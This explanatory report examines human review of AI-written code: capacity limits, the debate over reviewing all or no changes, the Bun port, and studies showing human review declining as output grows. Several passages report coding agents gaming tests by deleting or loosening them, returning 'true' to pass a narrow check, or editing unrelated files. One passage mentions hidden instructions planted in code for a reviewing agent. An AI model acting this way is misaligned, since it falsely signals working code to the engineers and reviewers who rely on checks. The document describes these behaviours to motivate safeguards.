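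A single figure also doesn't suit every kind of work. In the JetBrains survey, developers who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in web software, said agents generated 54–55% of their code on average. Those who used C or C++, the usual languages for controlling machinery such as brakes, wrote 38% by hand. In Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*, JetBrains manager Nadia Rinsky says developers may be able to hand over more of an early prototype, while a critical service could need a person to review every change closely.

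### A limit based on review capacity

The most useful part of a fixed split is the limit on how much AI output people have to check, but a percentage is the wrong way to set that limit. If a team keeps giving AI 70% of its changes while its total output doubles from 100 to 200 changes, reviewers have to check 140 AI changes instead of 70.

At Anthropic, the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Under a strict 30% limit, AI could still write more than 13 times an engineer's entire average output in 2024. Few companies will have grown this fast, but even with slower growth, a fixed percentage lets the amount of AI code rise. A Harvard study reported in UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania*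 found that the average time to merge a pull request rose by 49% after companies adopted coding agents.

A team can instead set the limit in hours of review. Suppose its reviewers have 30 hours a week for AI-written changes, and a proper review takes an hour for a braking change and six minutes for a minor one. They can check 20 braking changes and 100 minor ones. Even if the agents could produce another 200 minor changes, they open no new pull requests until the reviewers catch up. More reviewers would raise this limit, as would a quicker review method that finds just as many errors, but a faster model would not.

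The team still needs some estimate of severity to decide which changes AI may write. The limit also has no effect on full execution, which uses no reviewer time, but the team could limit those releases to the number it can monitor and withdraw. To keep engineers in practice, it could have each of them write and debug a few changes a month without AI.

All these figures come from software, and a limit based on hours may work differently in other engineering fields. A single load calculation for a bridge can take an engineer days to check, so even a small increase in AI output could give her more than she has time to check.

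## Human review of every change, or of none

A team that reviews everything an AI produces, or nothing, doesn't have to forecast how severe an error would be or choose a percentage to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the two extremes of a heated debate among software developers. For universal review, it cites OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system. For no human review, it cites the software companies StrongDM and OpenAI. OWASP and StrongDM hold the extreme positions, but Debian and OpenAI are less absolute.

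### Rules that require a human

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells teams not to deploy AI-generated code "that no human has reviewed and approved". Every change needs a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and upkeep. The team should record who approved the change and which tool and model version wrote it. Comments from an AI reviewer don't replace human review. OWASP makes no exception for harmless changes, so its rule excludes full execution.

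Part of OWASP's case is that an agent's work can look better than it is. An agent can make a failing test pass by deleting it, loosening what it checks, or rewriting it to expect the faulty behaviour. Agents also change files that have nothing to do with the request. The engineer who asked for a smoother changeover might read the braking code carefully and overlook an edit to the script that sends software to the cars. OWASP calls missing such edits the most common failure in reviews of agents' work, though it gives no figures. If reviewers do often miss them, that is also a reason to doubt the reviews that OWASP requires.

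Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about language models in August 2026. The winning text in the *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and they remain responsible for the result. A ban needed three votes in favour for every vote against, but received 144 in favour and 257 against.

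Newman and colleagues say that Debian requires human review of all pull requests, but under the adopted text the person who prompted the AI can do the review, and no second person has to look. This arrangement is common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that 40.1% of agents' pull requests on GitHub had no human reviewer except the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

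The engineer who requested a change and a colleague who reviews it are good at catching different errors. An engineer who asked for a threshold of 12 knows that she meant kilometres per hour, so she is well placed to notice that the agent used metres per second. A colleague is more likely to notice that 12 was a poor choice.

### Who answers for the work

The accountability argument is that someone has to answer for a change that does harm, and an AI can't. OWASP holds the developer who approved the code responsible, even if she says the AI wrote it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for this.

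Outside software, human review is often a legal duty. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer generally has to sign and seal the plans for structures such as bridges and public buildings. She may seal only work that she did or supervised, and she can lose her licence for sealing work she didn't control. If an AI produces the load calculation, the engineer who seals it is still responsible for it. These documents therefore need human review, however rarely the AI makes mistakes.

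But a seal doesn't necessarily mean that a second engineer has checked the work, or that anyone has read every line of it. Structural engineers seal designs that depend on analysis software without repeating all of its arithmetic. They can check the inputs and compare the results with a simpler calculation. Sealing therefore supports the demand for a responsible person better than the demand for a full review of everything.

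Making someone responsible for a change gives her a reason to look for errors, but if she has no time or can't follow the work, she takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

### What people learn from review

Code review also spreads knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues list training newcomers and keeping the team aware of its own system among the purposes of review. Supporters of Debian's failed ban argued that newcomers who depend on a language model don't learn how to prepare software for Debian, so they can't replace a developer who burns out. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which AI users learned less about a new library, gives this argument some support.

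Requiring review may not be enough to preserve its teaching value. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company and asked some of them to compare reviews now with reviews before AI-assisted coding. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change when asked, while 26% said this happened less often. These are recollections from one company, but they suggest that a rule requiring authors to understand their changes, such as Debian's, protects what reviewers can learn in a way that a second reviewer alone wouldn't, because a reviewer can't learn the reason for a design from an author who doesn't know it.

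### The case for leaving humans out

At StrongDM, a three-person team founded in July 2025 forbids people to write or review code. People instead state what the software should do and correct the system as a whole. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, traces this approach to a change he saw in late 2024. Until then, when an agent worked on a program for a long time, errors accumulated until the program collapsed. With a newer model, he says, long runs began to accumulate correct work instead.

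*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which human review is allowed but not required. Three engineers, later seven, directed the coding agent Codex for five months and wrote no code. Codex produced about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. The team lets most changes through without waiting for a person because agents produce far more than people can read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this approach would be irresponsible in a project with low output.

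In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes a general argument for such practice. He considers requiring people to review AI-written code a dead end for two reasons. First, the code looks plausible, and reading it carefully takes so much effort that people approve it because the tests pass. Second, agents speed up writing but not reading, so the queue grows and reviews become more superficial. He concludes that an independent agent should review the code, and that a person should step in only if the agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set risk threshold.

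Monperrus also answers the arguments about learning and accountability. He says agents can write explanations for each change, and teams can preserve informal learning through pair programming and mentoring. But an explanation helps only if someone reads it, and a required review at least gives a colleague a reason to open the change. He argues that ethical scrutiny belongs in the requirements and in monitoring after release. He still keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. His proposal is therefore closer to the severity-based view than its title suggests and compatible with an engineer's seal.

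The evidence for leaving humans out of review is thin. Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo gives defect figures, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that his team's results will carry over to projects without a similar investment in tooling. Monperrus presents no new data, and much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults already described to them. It doesn't test whether they can find faults that nobody has described, as a reviewer must. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, still see a need for human reviewers because even the best review agent they tested missed more than a fifth of known bugs.

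### What replaces the reviewer

Without a human reviewer, other controls have to detect errors, and people have to do more of their work before the agent starts. Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first because it had not described the project well enough. An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head, so the engineers moved those decisions into the repository. For the braking change, the specification would have to include the unit as well as the number 12.

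The next control is a set of tests that the agent can't see or edit. McCarthy's team found that an agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true". The team therefore began to describe complete user tasks, which it calls scenarios, and often stores them outside the code. For the car, a scenario might have a driver slow from 50 km/h to a stop, with the friction brakes taking over at 12 km/h. The code with the wrong unit would fail this scenario. As with ordinary tests, the scenario has to come from someone who knows the requirement.

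StrongDM scores the results by "satisfaction", the share of all observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge each run, which suits software whose correct output varies. But a high overall score can hide a serious fault. If 980 of 1,000 runs succeed, satisfaction is 98%, but the 20 failures could all occur when the car brakes on ice. A car maker would need a separate pass mark for each dangerous scenario.

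The team built working imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. A car maker would use a simulated vehicle in the same way. Errors in the simulation would then add a new risk, because code that works on a simulated brake may fail on a real one.

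At OpenAI, Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they find no more problems. Automatic rules also block code that breaks the planned structure of the program. Monperrus suggests using several agents based on different models and requiring them to agree, since an agent may miss the kind of error that its own model tends to make. He acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to a reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

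Monitoring and rollback deal with errors that get past all of this. Monitoring means watching the software in use for signs of a fault, and rollback means restoring the previous version. Together they limit the loss if a fault shows up quickly and does no lasting harm, as with a slow web page, but a braking fault that appears only on wet roads might not show up until someone has crashed.

These controls also take money and labour. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $220,000 over 220 working days, though this includes the cost of writing the code. Lopopolo's engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI code until they gave most of that work to agents. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether a program built this way will stay coherent over several years.

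### The Bun port

The rewriting of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, shows what agents can do when a strong test suite already exists. Jarred Sumner created Bun in the programming language Zig and later used agents to translate it into another language, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

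The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran four groups of 16 agents, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each change went through two adversarial reviews, in which the reviewer tries to find fault. Other agents presumably did the reviews, since no person could have kept up. None of the translated code compiled at first, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

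In passages that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says the project took 11 days and added more than a million lines. For most of that time he watched the agents, read their output for problems, and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read a million lines. Sumner relied instead on the adversarial reviews and on a test suite with a million assertions, each checking one expected result. The suite didn't depend on the programming language, so he could use it on the new version too. He decided to merge the work after most of the tests passed and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original.

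Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new code was in use. Sumner published his account only three weeks after the switch, so rare faults may have had little time to appear.

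The port is good evidence that a team can replace a large program without anyone reading every line, if the team already has thorough tests that the agents didn't write. It doesn't support a ban on human involvement, because Sumner supervised the process and decided to merge. The case is also unusually favourable, because the old program showed what the new one should do. A car maker that translated its braking software into another language could feed the same recorded sensor data to both versions and compare their commands. That comparison couldn't show whether the fix to the jolt was right, because the new version is supposed to behave differently and someone has to decide what "smooth" means.

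### Where the views part

*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's account published on the website of the programmer Martin Fowler, recommends directing human input to where it matters most. Whether that means every change, some or none depends on how much loss a human review prevents. For one change, the average is:

**error rate × share of errors the automatic checks miss × share of those the reviewer finds × loss per error**

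Suppose 5% of changes contain an error, the automatic checks miss 20% of those errors, and a reviewer finds half of the ones they miss. If a review costs 50 euros, it pays for itself when an error would cost more than 10,000 euros. In that case, the team should review changes to braking and skip changes to log messages, as the severity-based view recommends. If the reviewer finds only 2% of the errors that the checks miss, the break-even point rises to 250,000 euros, and there is little reason to review most changes. If nobody can tell beforehand which changes are dangerous, the team can't apply a threshold, and reviewing everything makes more sense as long as the average loss from an error is above the break-even point.

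The formula leaves out what people learn from reviewing and who should be responsible, and the second of these is partly a matter of law. The rest of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can answer:

- Do reviewers have time to read what agents produce?
- How many of the errors that pass the automatic checks do they find?
- Can an AI reviewer find those errors, or does it miss the same ones as the AI that wrote the code?
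- How reliably can a team tell in advance which changes could do serious harm?
- How long a record, and of what kind, would show that a team can safely stop reviewing a type of task?

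## Whether reviewers keep pace with the volume of AI output

Human reviewers can catch an error only if they have time to read the change that contains it. At one software company, the number of changes roughly tripled in about a year while the number of reviewers rose by half, and the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Many developers elsewhere also say they struggle to keep up. Records from open-source projects provide some evidence to the contrary.

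### A target to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, which doesn't reflect how carefully the code was reviewed. It set no limit on the use of AI coding tools, so output had unusual room to grow.

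The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They are telemetry, which software records automatically as people work, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion.

Comparing the company before and after the announcement would mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed in those months. He and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much each developer's monthly output changed after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is roughly 4 pull requests a month.

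The method assumes that without AI, the output of the developers who adopted it would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. The assumption would still fail if developers changed their working habits in the same month they took up AI. They did work on slightly more days, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

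Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 by April 2026, according to the main estimate. The raw average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, because it also includes whatever else raised output across the company. Other statistical methods give smaller effects, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

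The company's total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. How much of that increase AI caused hardly matters to reviewers, since someone has to check every extra change. The review figures below are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't show how much AI affected reviewing.

### Nine times as many unreviewed changes

Some human reviews at the company included a written comment, and others were silent approvals, without one. The table applies the shares of each to 1,000 changes before the increase and 3,100 after it. Reviews by a change's own author don't count.

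| Human review | Share before | Share after | Changes before | Changes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 651 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,457 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 110 | 992 |

The number of changes that no other human reviewed therefore rose about ninefold, although their share only tripled. This assumes that another human still reviewed 89% of changes in early 2025, the starting point for the rise in volume. If that figure had already fallen to 85% by then, the increase would be between six- and sevenfold.

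The number of changes with some human review more than doubled, from 890 to 2,108, and the number with a written comment rose by two thirds. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes for each reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if she had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without it. The figures don't prove this, because she may have read those changes carefully and found nothing wrong, but it would be surprising if twice as many changes suddenly needed no comment.

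The decline in human review seems to have affected code that people wrote themselves as well as agents' work. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

By April 2026, about 90% of the company's changes carried the AI label. If neither the author nor a colleague read one of these changes, it went through at full execution, possibly without anyone having chosen that level.

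### What automated review would have to make up

Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. This increase doesn't show whether AI reviewers are good enough to replace people, but some hypothetical figures illustrate how good they would have to be.

Suppose 5% of changes contain an error, and that a human reviewer who comments on a change finds half of the errors, while one who approves without commenting finds a tenth. Human reviewers would then miss about 38 of the 50 errors in the first 1,000 changes, and about 131 of the 155 errors in the later 3,100. Suppose also that AI reviewers are as likely to find an error that humans miss as one that humans catch.

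The AI reviewers need to find only about 16% of the errors in the changes they examine to keep the company's overall detection probability where it was, but about 91% to keep the number of missed errors where it was. The second figure is higher because three times as many changes contain three times as many errors. A manager who hears that the detection probability hasn't fallen might therefore still see more than three times as many faults reach customers.

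### Where the delay went

Changes with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He et al. think this suggests that reviewers engaged more with the AI-labeled changes, though those changes may also have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

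The slowest changes give a better picture of the queue. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of merged changes went from first commit to merge. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell, possibly because the company had cleared its backlog.

For changes that received a written human comment, though, merge time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. Overall merge time improved because fewer changes received this kind of review, and late in the period the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval instead. A team that tracks only its average merge time could mistake this for faster reviewing.

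### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

One could reply that human review may have been doing little good. If careless approval had let many more faults through, engineers would probably have undone more of the merged changes, but the share of changes that undo an earlier one fell slightly. The merge rate also stayed fairly steady, falling from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. A team that approves everything without reading it merges 100% of its changes. As He and colleagues point out, once review becomes lenient or automatic, the standard for merging has changed.

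Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they have problems too. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8. As a share of all changes, reverts fell by about a fifth, even though each developer was undoing more changes. Reverts also count only the faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change. An engineer who discovers that the friction brakes take over at the wrong speed would probably just correct the number, which would be recorded as a bug fix.

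Bug fixes per developer rose faster than anything else, to 2.6 times the earlier number. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, but they checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that the developers were busier rather than that the code was worse. The check doesn't show whether the fix touched the same files, and it leaves out repairs by colleagues and faults that took longer than two weeks to appear.

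He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. Their data don't include customer incidents or the harm each fault caused. A company that makes support software might accept a few more small faults in return for twice the output. A car maker would want to know how severe the faults were before accepting the same trade-off.

### Open-source projects show a different trend

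Agarwal and colleagues collected the full pull request histories of public GitHub projects in which coding agents had been active. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human-written changes. The projects seem to have started by merging agents' work without human review, then begun to treat it like human-written work. Two of the researchers also worked on the company study, but the two studies use separate data.

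Several things could explain the difference. Open-source maintainers had no company target to meet, and they can leave a stranger's change unmerged for as long as they like. The figures count only merged changes, so they leave out work that went unmerged because nobody had time to read it. They also give the share of merged agent-written changes that went unreviewed, not the number. If the projects merged more than about 3.6 times as many agent-written changes in early 2026 as in mid-2025, the number of unreviewed ones still rose.

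The result also depends on whether the developer who asked the agent for a change counts as a reviewer of that change. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which is closer to what happened at the company.

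The open-source data show that a decline in human review isn't inevitable. They are weaker evidence that maintainers have the time to keep reviewing, because they don't include how long each review took or how much work was waiting for review.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers whether they felt rushed or wanted to read more closely, which telemetry can't show. They surveyed a random sample of reviewers at one large software company in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. They had first interviewed 24 of the company's developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot.

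Every interviewee mentioned trouble keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. In the survey, 3.4 times as many people agreed as disagreed that keeping up had been difficult. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said easier.

The table gives some of the other answers. The last two columns come from smaller groups of about 240 to 320 people who had reviewed code professionally before AI. The rest of each group saw no change.

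| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than she wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
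| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Some answers were negative, but respondents reported more useful descriptions than before, perhaps because an agent writes one every time and hurried engineers often didn't. They saw no overall change in testing.

The increase in subtly incorrect code matters most for the risk of an error. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved the reported problem in an email program but would have broken the way nearly everyone read their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Such code takes longer to check because nothing about it looks wrong, so reviewers have more work even if the number of changes stays the same.

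However, reviewers can only report the errors they notice. They may find more faults in AI-written code because they have become more suspicious of it, or miss faults they would once have caught because they read less thoroughly. The survey therefore can't show whether the code itself got worse.

The answers about thoroughness fit the company records better. About 47% of respondents said that, more often than before, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, and the other company's records show fewer changes with a written comment. Because these are different kinds of evidence from different companies, faulty memories or one firm's odd habits are less likely to explain the pattern. However, only 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and frustrated reviewers may have been keener to take part.

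For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, many of them from open-source projects. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests that needed review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers looked for people who had worked with AI-written changes.

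### Why AI review hasn't solved the problem

Reviewers who have too much to read can use AI to help them, and 82% of Newman and colleagues' respondents had already used it for reviewing. 93% had seen an automatic reviewer comment on changes they were reviewing. Of those asked how AI had affected their reviews, 78% thought it had made them better and 68% thought it had made them faster.

Yet Newman and colleagues found that people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. The study also looked at how often people used AI to review, whether they had seen AI comments on the changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of these was associated with less difficulty.

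A reviewer with a long queue has more reason to try AI than one with an empty queue, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the tools make matters worse. One interviewee built his own review agent when he realised that reviews could fill eight hours a day, and he might have been even further behind without it. Nearly everyone had some experience of AI review, so there were also few non-users to compare with.

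The most likely explanation is that AI saves some time on each review, but not enough to offset the extra volume. It also creates work. 53% of respondents found the AI's comments too long or complicated at least half the time, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify that often. If a review takes 30 minutes by hand and 20 with AI, a reviewer with ten hours a week can handle 30 changes instead of 20, but she'll still fall behind if 40 arrive.

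In the records from He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers examined most changes by the end, but there were still twice as many changes per human reviewer as before. AI review reduced the load mainly where the company let it replace a human reviewer, and its accuracy matters far more there than where it only assists one.

### Who does the work that the author left out

Agents make changes easy to produce, but someone still has to find out what each change is for, whether it works, and who will maintain it. If the author doesn't, the reviewer has to. Rahman and colleagues call this leftover work "reviewability debt".

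Suppose the engineer asks an agent to fix the car's jolt and submits the result without reading it. She saves half an hour, but her colleague then spends an hour working out why the agent changed the speed threshold and what else depends on it. The team counts merged changes, so she looks productive and her colleague's extra hour goes unrecorded. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had been through something similar and described it as "zero responsibility on the authors".

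Many reviewers have begun to return this work to the person submitting the change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 66.5% wanted an AI-written change to pass its automatic tests before they would start reading, 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whether a person or an AI had written the code. The most common reason for putting off a change was a vague description that seemed to come from an AI (64.9%). About half would put off a change that altered the program's behaviour without new tests, or a very large one that the author hadn't divided into parts.

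Rahman and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a code change without further explanation if it had passed the tests. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it did, 52.3% said they probably would if a human had written the change, and 19.7% if an AI had. The true effect of AI authorship is likely to be smaller than this gap, because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently. But the caution is reasonable, given how much tests can miss.

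These rules protect reviewers but put newcomers at some disadvantage. Reviewers may struggle to tell a newcomer who used AI carefully from one who pasted in whatever it produced. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 open-source repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without the influx of AI-written contributions. Some of the unmerged changes may have deserved rejection, but a project that turns away careful newcomers will have fewer reviewers later.

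Agarwal and colleagues warn of a similar loop inside teams. In the roughly 3,100 blog posts and online discussions they analyzed, developers argued that hurried reviews leave people understanding their own code less well, which makes the next review slower and less reliable. The researchers present this as a theory for others to test. If it's right, a team can't treat a few months of superficial review as a temporary shortcut, because it will be less able to review properly afterwards.

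### What might relieve reviewers

Newman and colleagues asked which measures had helped. People could choose only from those they had used or seen others use.

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% |
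| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about its code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The top two move work from the reviewer to the author. For the jolt, the engineer would read the agent's change herself, remove anything she hadn't asked for, and explain why the friction brakes should now take over at 12 km/h. This would take her a few minutes because she knows what she wanted.

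The last column favours common measures, since people could only vote for ones they had come across. Size limits look better when each measure is judged only by the people who had seen it. About six in ten of those who had seen size limits put them in their top two, compared with just over a third for extra people or hours. All of this is opinion, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody tested whether any of the measures reduced delays or caught more errors.

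Even when a measure helps reviewers keep up, growing volume may soon cancel the gain. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, and 40% of changes come back for a second look of 15 minutes. The average change then takes 36 minutes to review, so reviewers with 60 hours a week can handle 100 changes. If authors check their own work and halve the number that come back, the average falls to 33 minutes and the same reviewers can handle 109. At He and colleagues' company, volume grew by about 9% a month on average, which would have cancelled the whole gain in a month.

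A team whose output is growing that fast must also decide what its reviewers will stop doing. Individual reviewers already decide this for themselves. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% said they had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% judged the risk of a change before deciding how much attention to give it. This can be sensible when time is limited, but if each reviewer chooses privately, nobody knows which parts of the code have gone unread. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and track the code they no longer read. A car maker could then choose to leave changes to log messages unreviewed, rather than discover later that nobody had reviewed the braking code.

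The alternative is to slow the supply of AI output, for example by setting a limit in hours of review. Of 171 practitioners who proposed rules to Rahman and colleagues, 17.5% suggested controls on volume, such as a cap on open AI-written pull requests. A cap reduces output, which a company with a target like the one in He and colleagues' study may not want. But output waiting in a queue isn't much use yet, and a cap also gives authors a reason to submit their best changes first.

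These records and surveys all concern software, where a company can merge a third of its changes without a second person reading them. A structural engineering firm can't do that with drawings that a licensed engineer has to seal. If AI doubled the number of calculations, drawings would probably wait longer for a seal, or engineers would check them faster. Faster checks would be harder to detect than unreviewed pull requests, because a drawing carries the same seal whether the engineer spent a day on it or ten minutes. A firm could watch for this by recording how long each check takes and how many corrections it produces, before and after it adopts AI.

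## Whether reviewers find the errors in the work they check

A reviewer with enough time to read a change can still miss the error in it. If she finds only half the errors when she reads carefully, giving her fewer changes to review will not raise that share.

Psychologists studied how well people supervise machines in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone reviewed AI-written code. Fewer experiments have studied engineers, and some of those record where reviewers look but not how many errors they catch. Much of the argument therefore rests on the older research, which applies only partly to code review.

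### People who supervise machines

Bainbridge (1983) describes what happens when designers try to automate the operator out of a process, for example in a chemical plant. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over is hard because the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't get that time.

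Watching is also hard to sustain. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on the paper, quotes Bainbridge as saying that even a highly motivated person can't keep her attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Better technology doesn't seem to have removed such problems. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that they had persisted in three fields, although the machines had become faster and more reliable.

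*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, distinguishes complacency from automation bias. Complacency means that people check an automatic system less than they should. It appears when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a reviewer with a long queue. Automation bias affects decisions that people make with a machine's advice, and it leads to errors of omission and commission. Suppose an AI reviewer reads the fix for the car's jolt before a human reviewer does. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the wrong unit after the AI has overlooked it, and an error of commission if she follows the AI's mistaken advice to change a correct threshold.

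Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so a company can't expect much from a reminder to "review AI code carefully".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from AI, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Annotating data is simpler than reviewing a program, but a reviewer also needs more effort to reject a change than to approve it. She can approve it with one click, but if she rejects it, she usually has to explain why and look at the change again later.

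### Where the loss appears among the four levels

Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments on tasks such as air traffic control and supervising unmanned aircraft. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked these degrees and calculated how closely people's results followed the ranking, on a scale from −1 to +1. A negative number means people did worse with more automation.

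| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it after a failure. The harm was greatest where the automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured such performance, so that figure is uncertain.

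This border lies between assistance and suggestion on the four levels of AI involvement. An AI that explains a function helps the engineer analyse the problem, but she still works out the answer. An AI that proposes a new threshold speed takes over part of the choice. The loss should therefore begin at suggestion and continue through generation and full execution. The proposed reason is that people understand a situation better when they have chosen the actions themselves. This is consistent with Balepur and colleagues' finding that students understood their code less well if an agent had written it.

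But a failure in these experiments meant that the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, as when an engineer has to repair the braking code herself during an outage of the AI service. A reviewer, by contrast, usually has to notice that the agent's finished change is wrong when nothing signals a failure.

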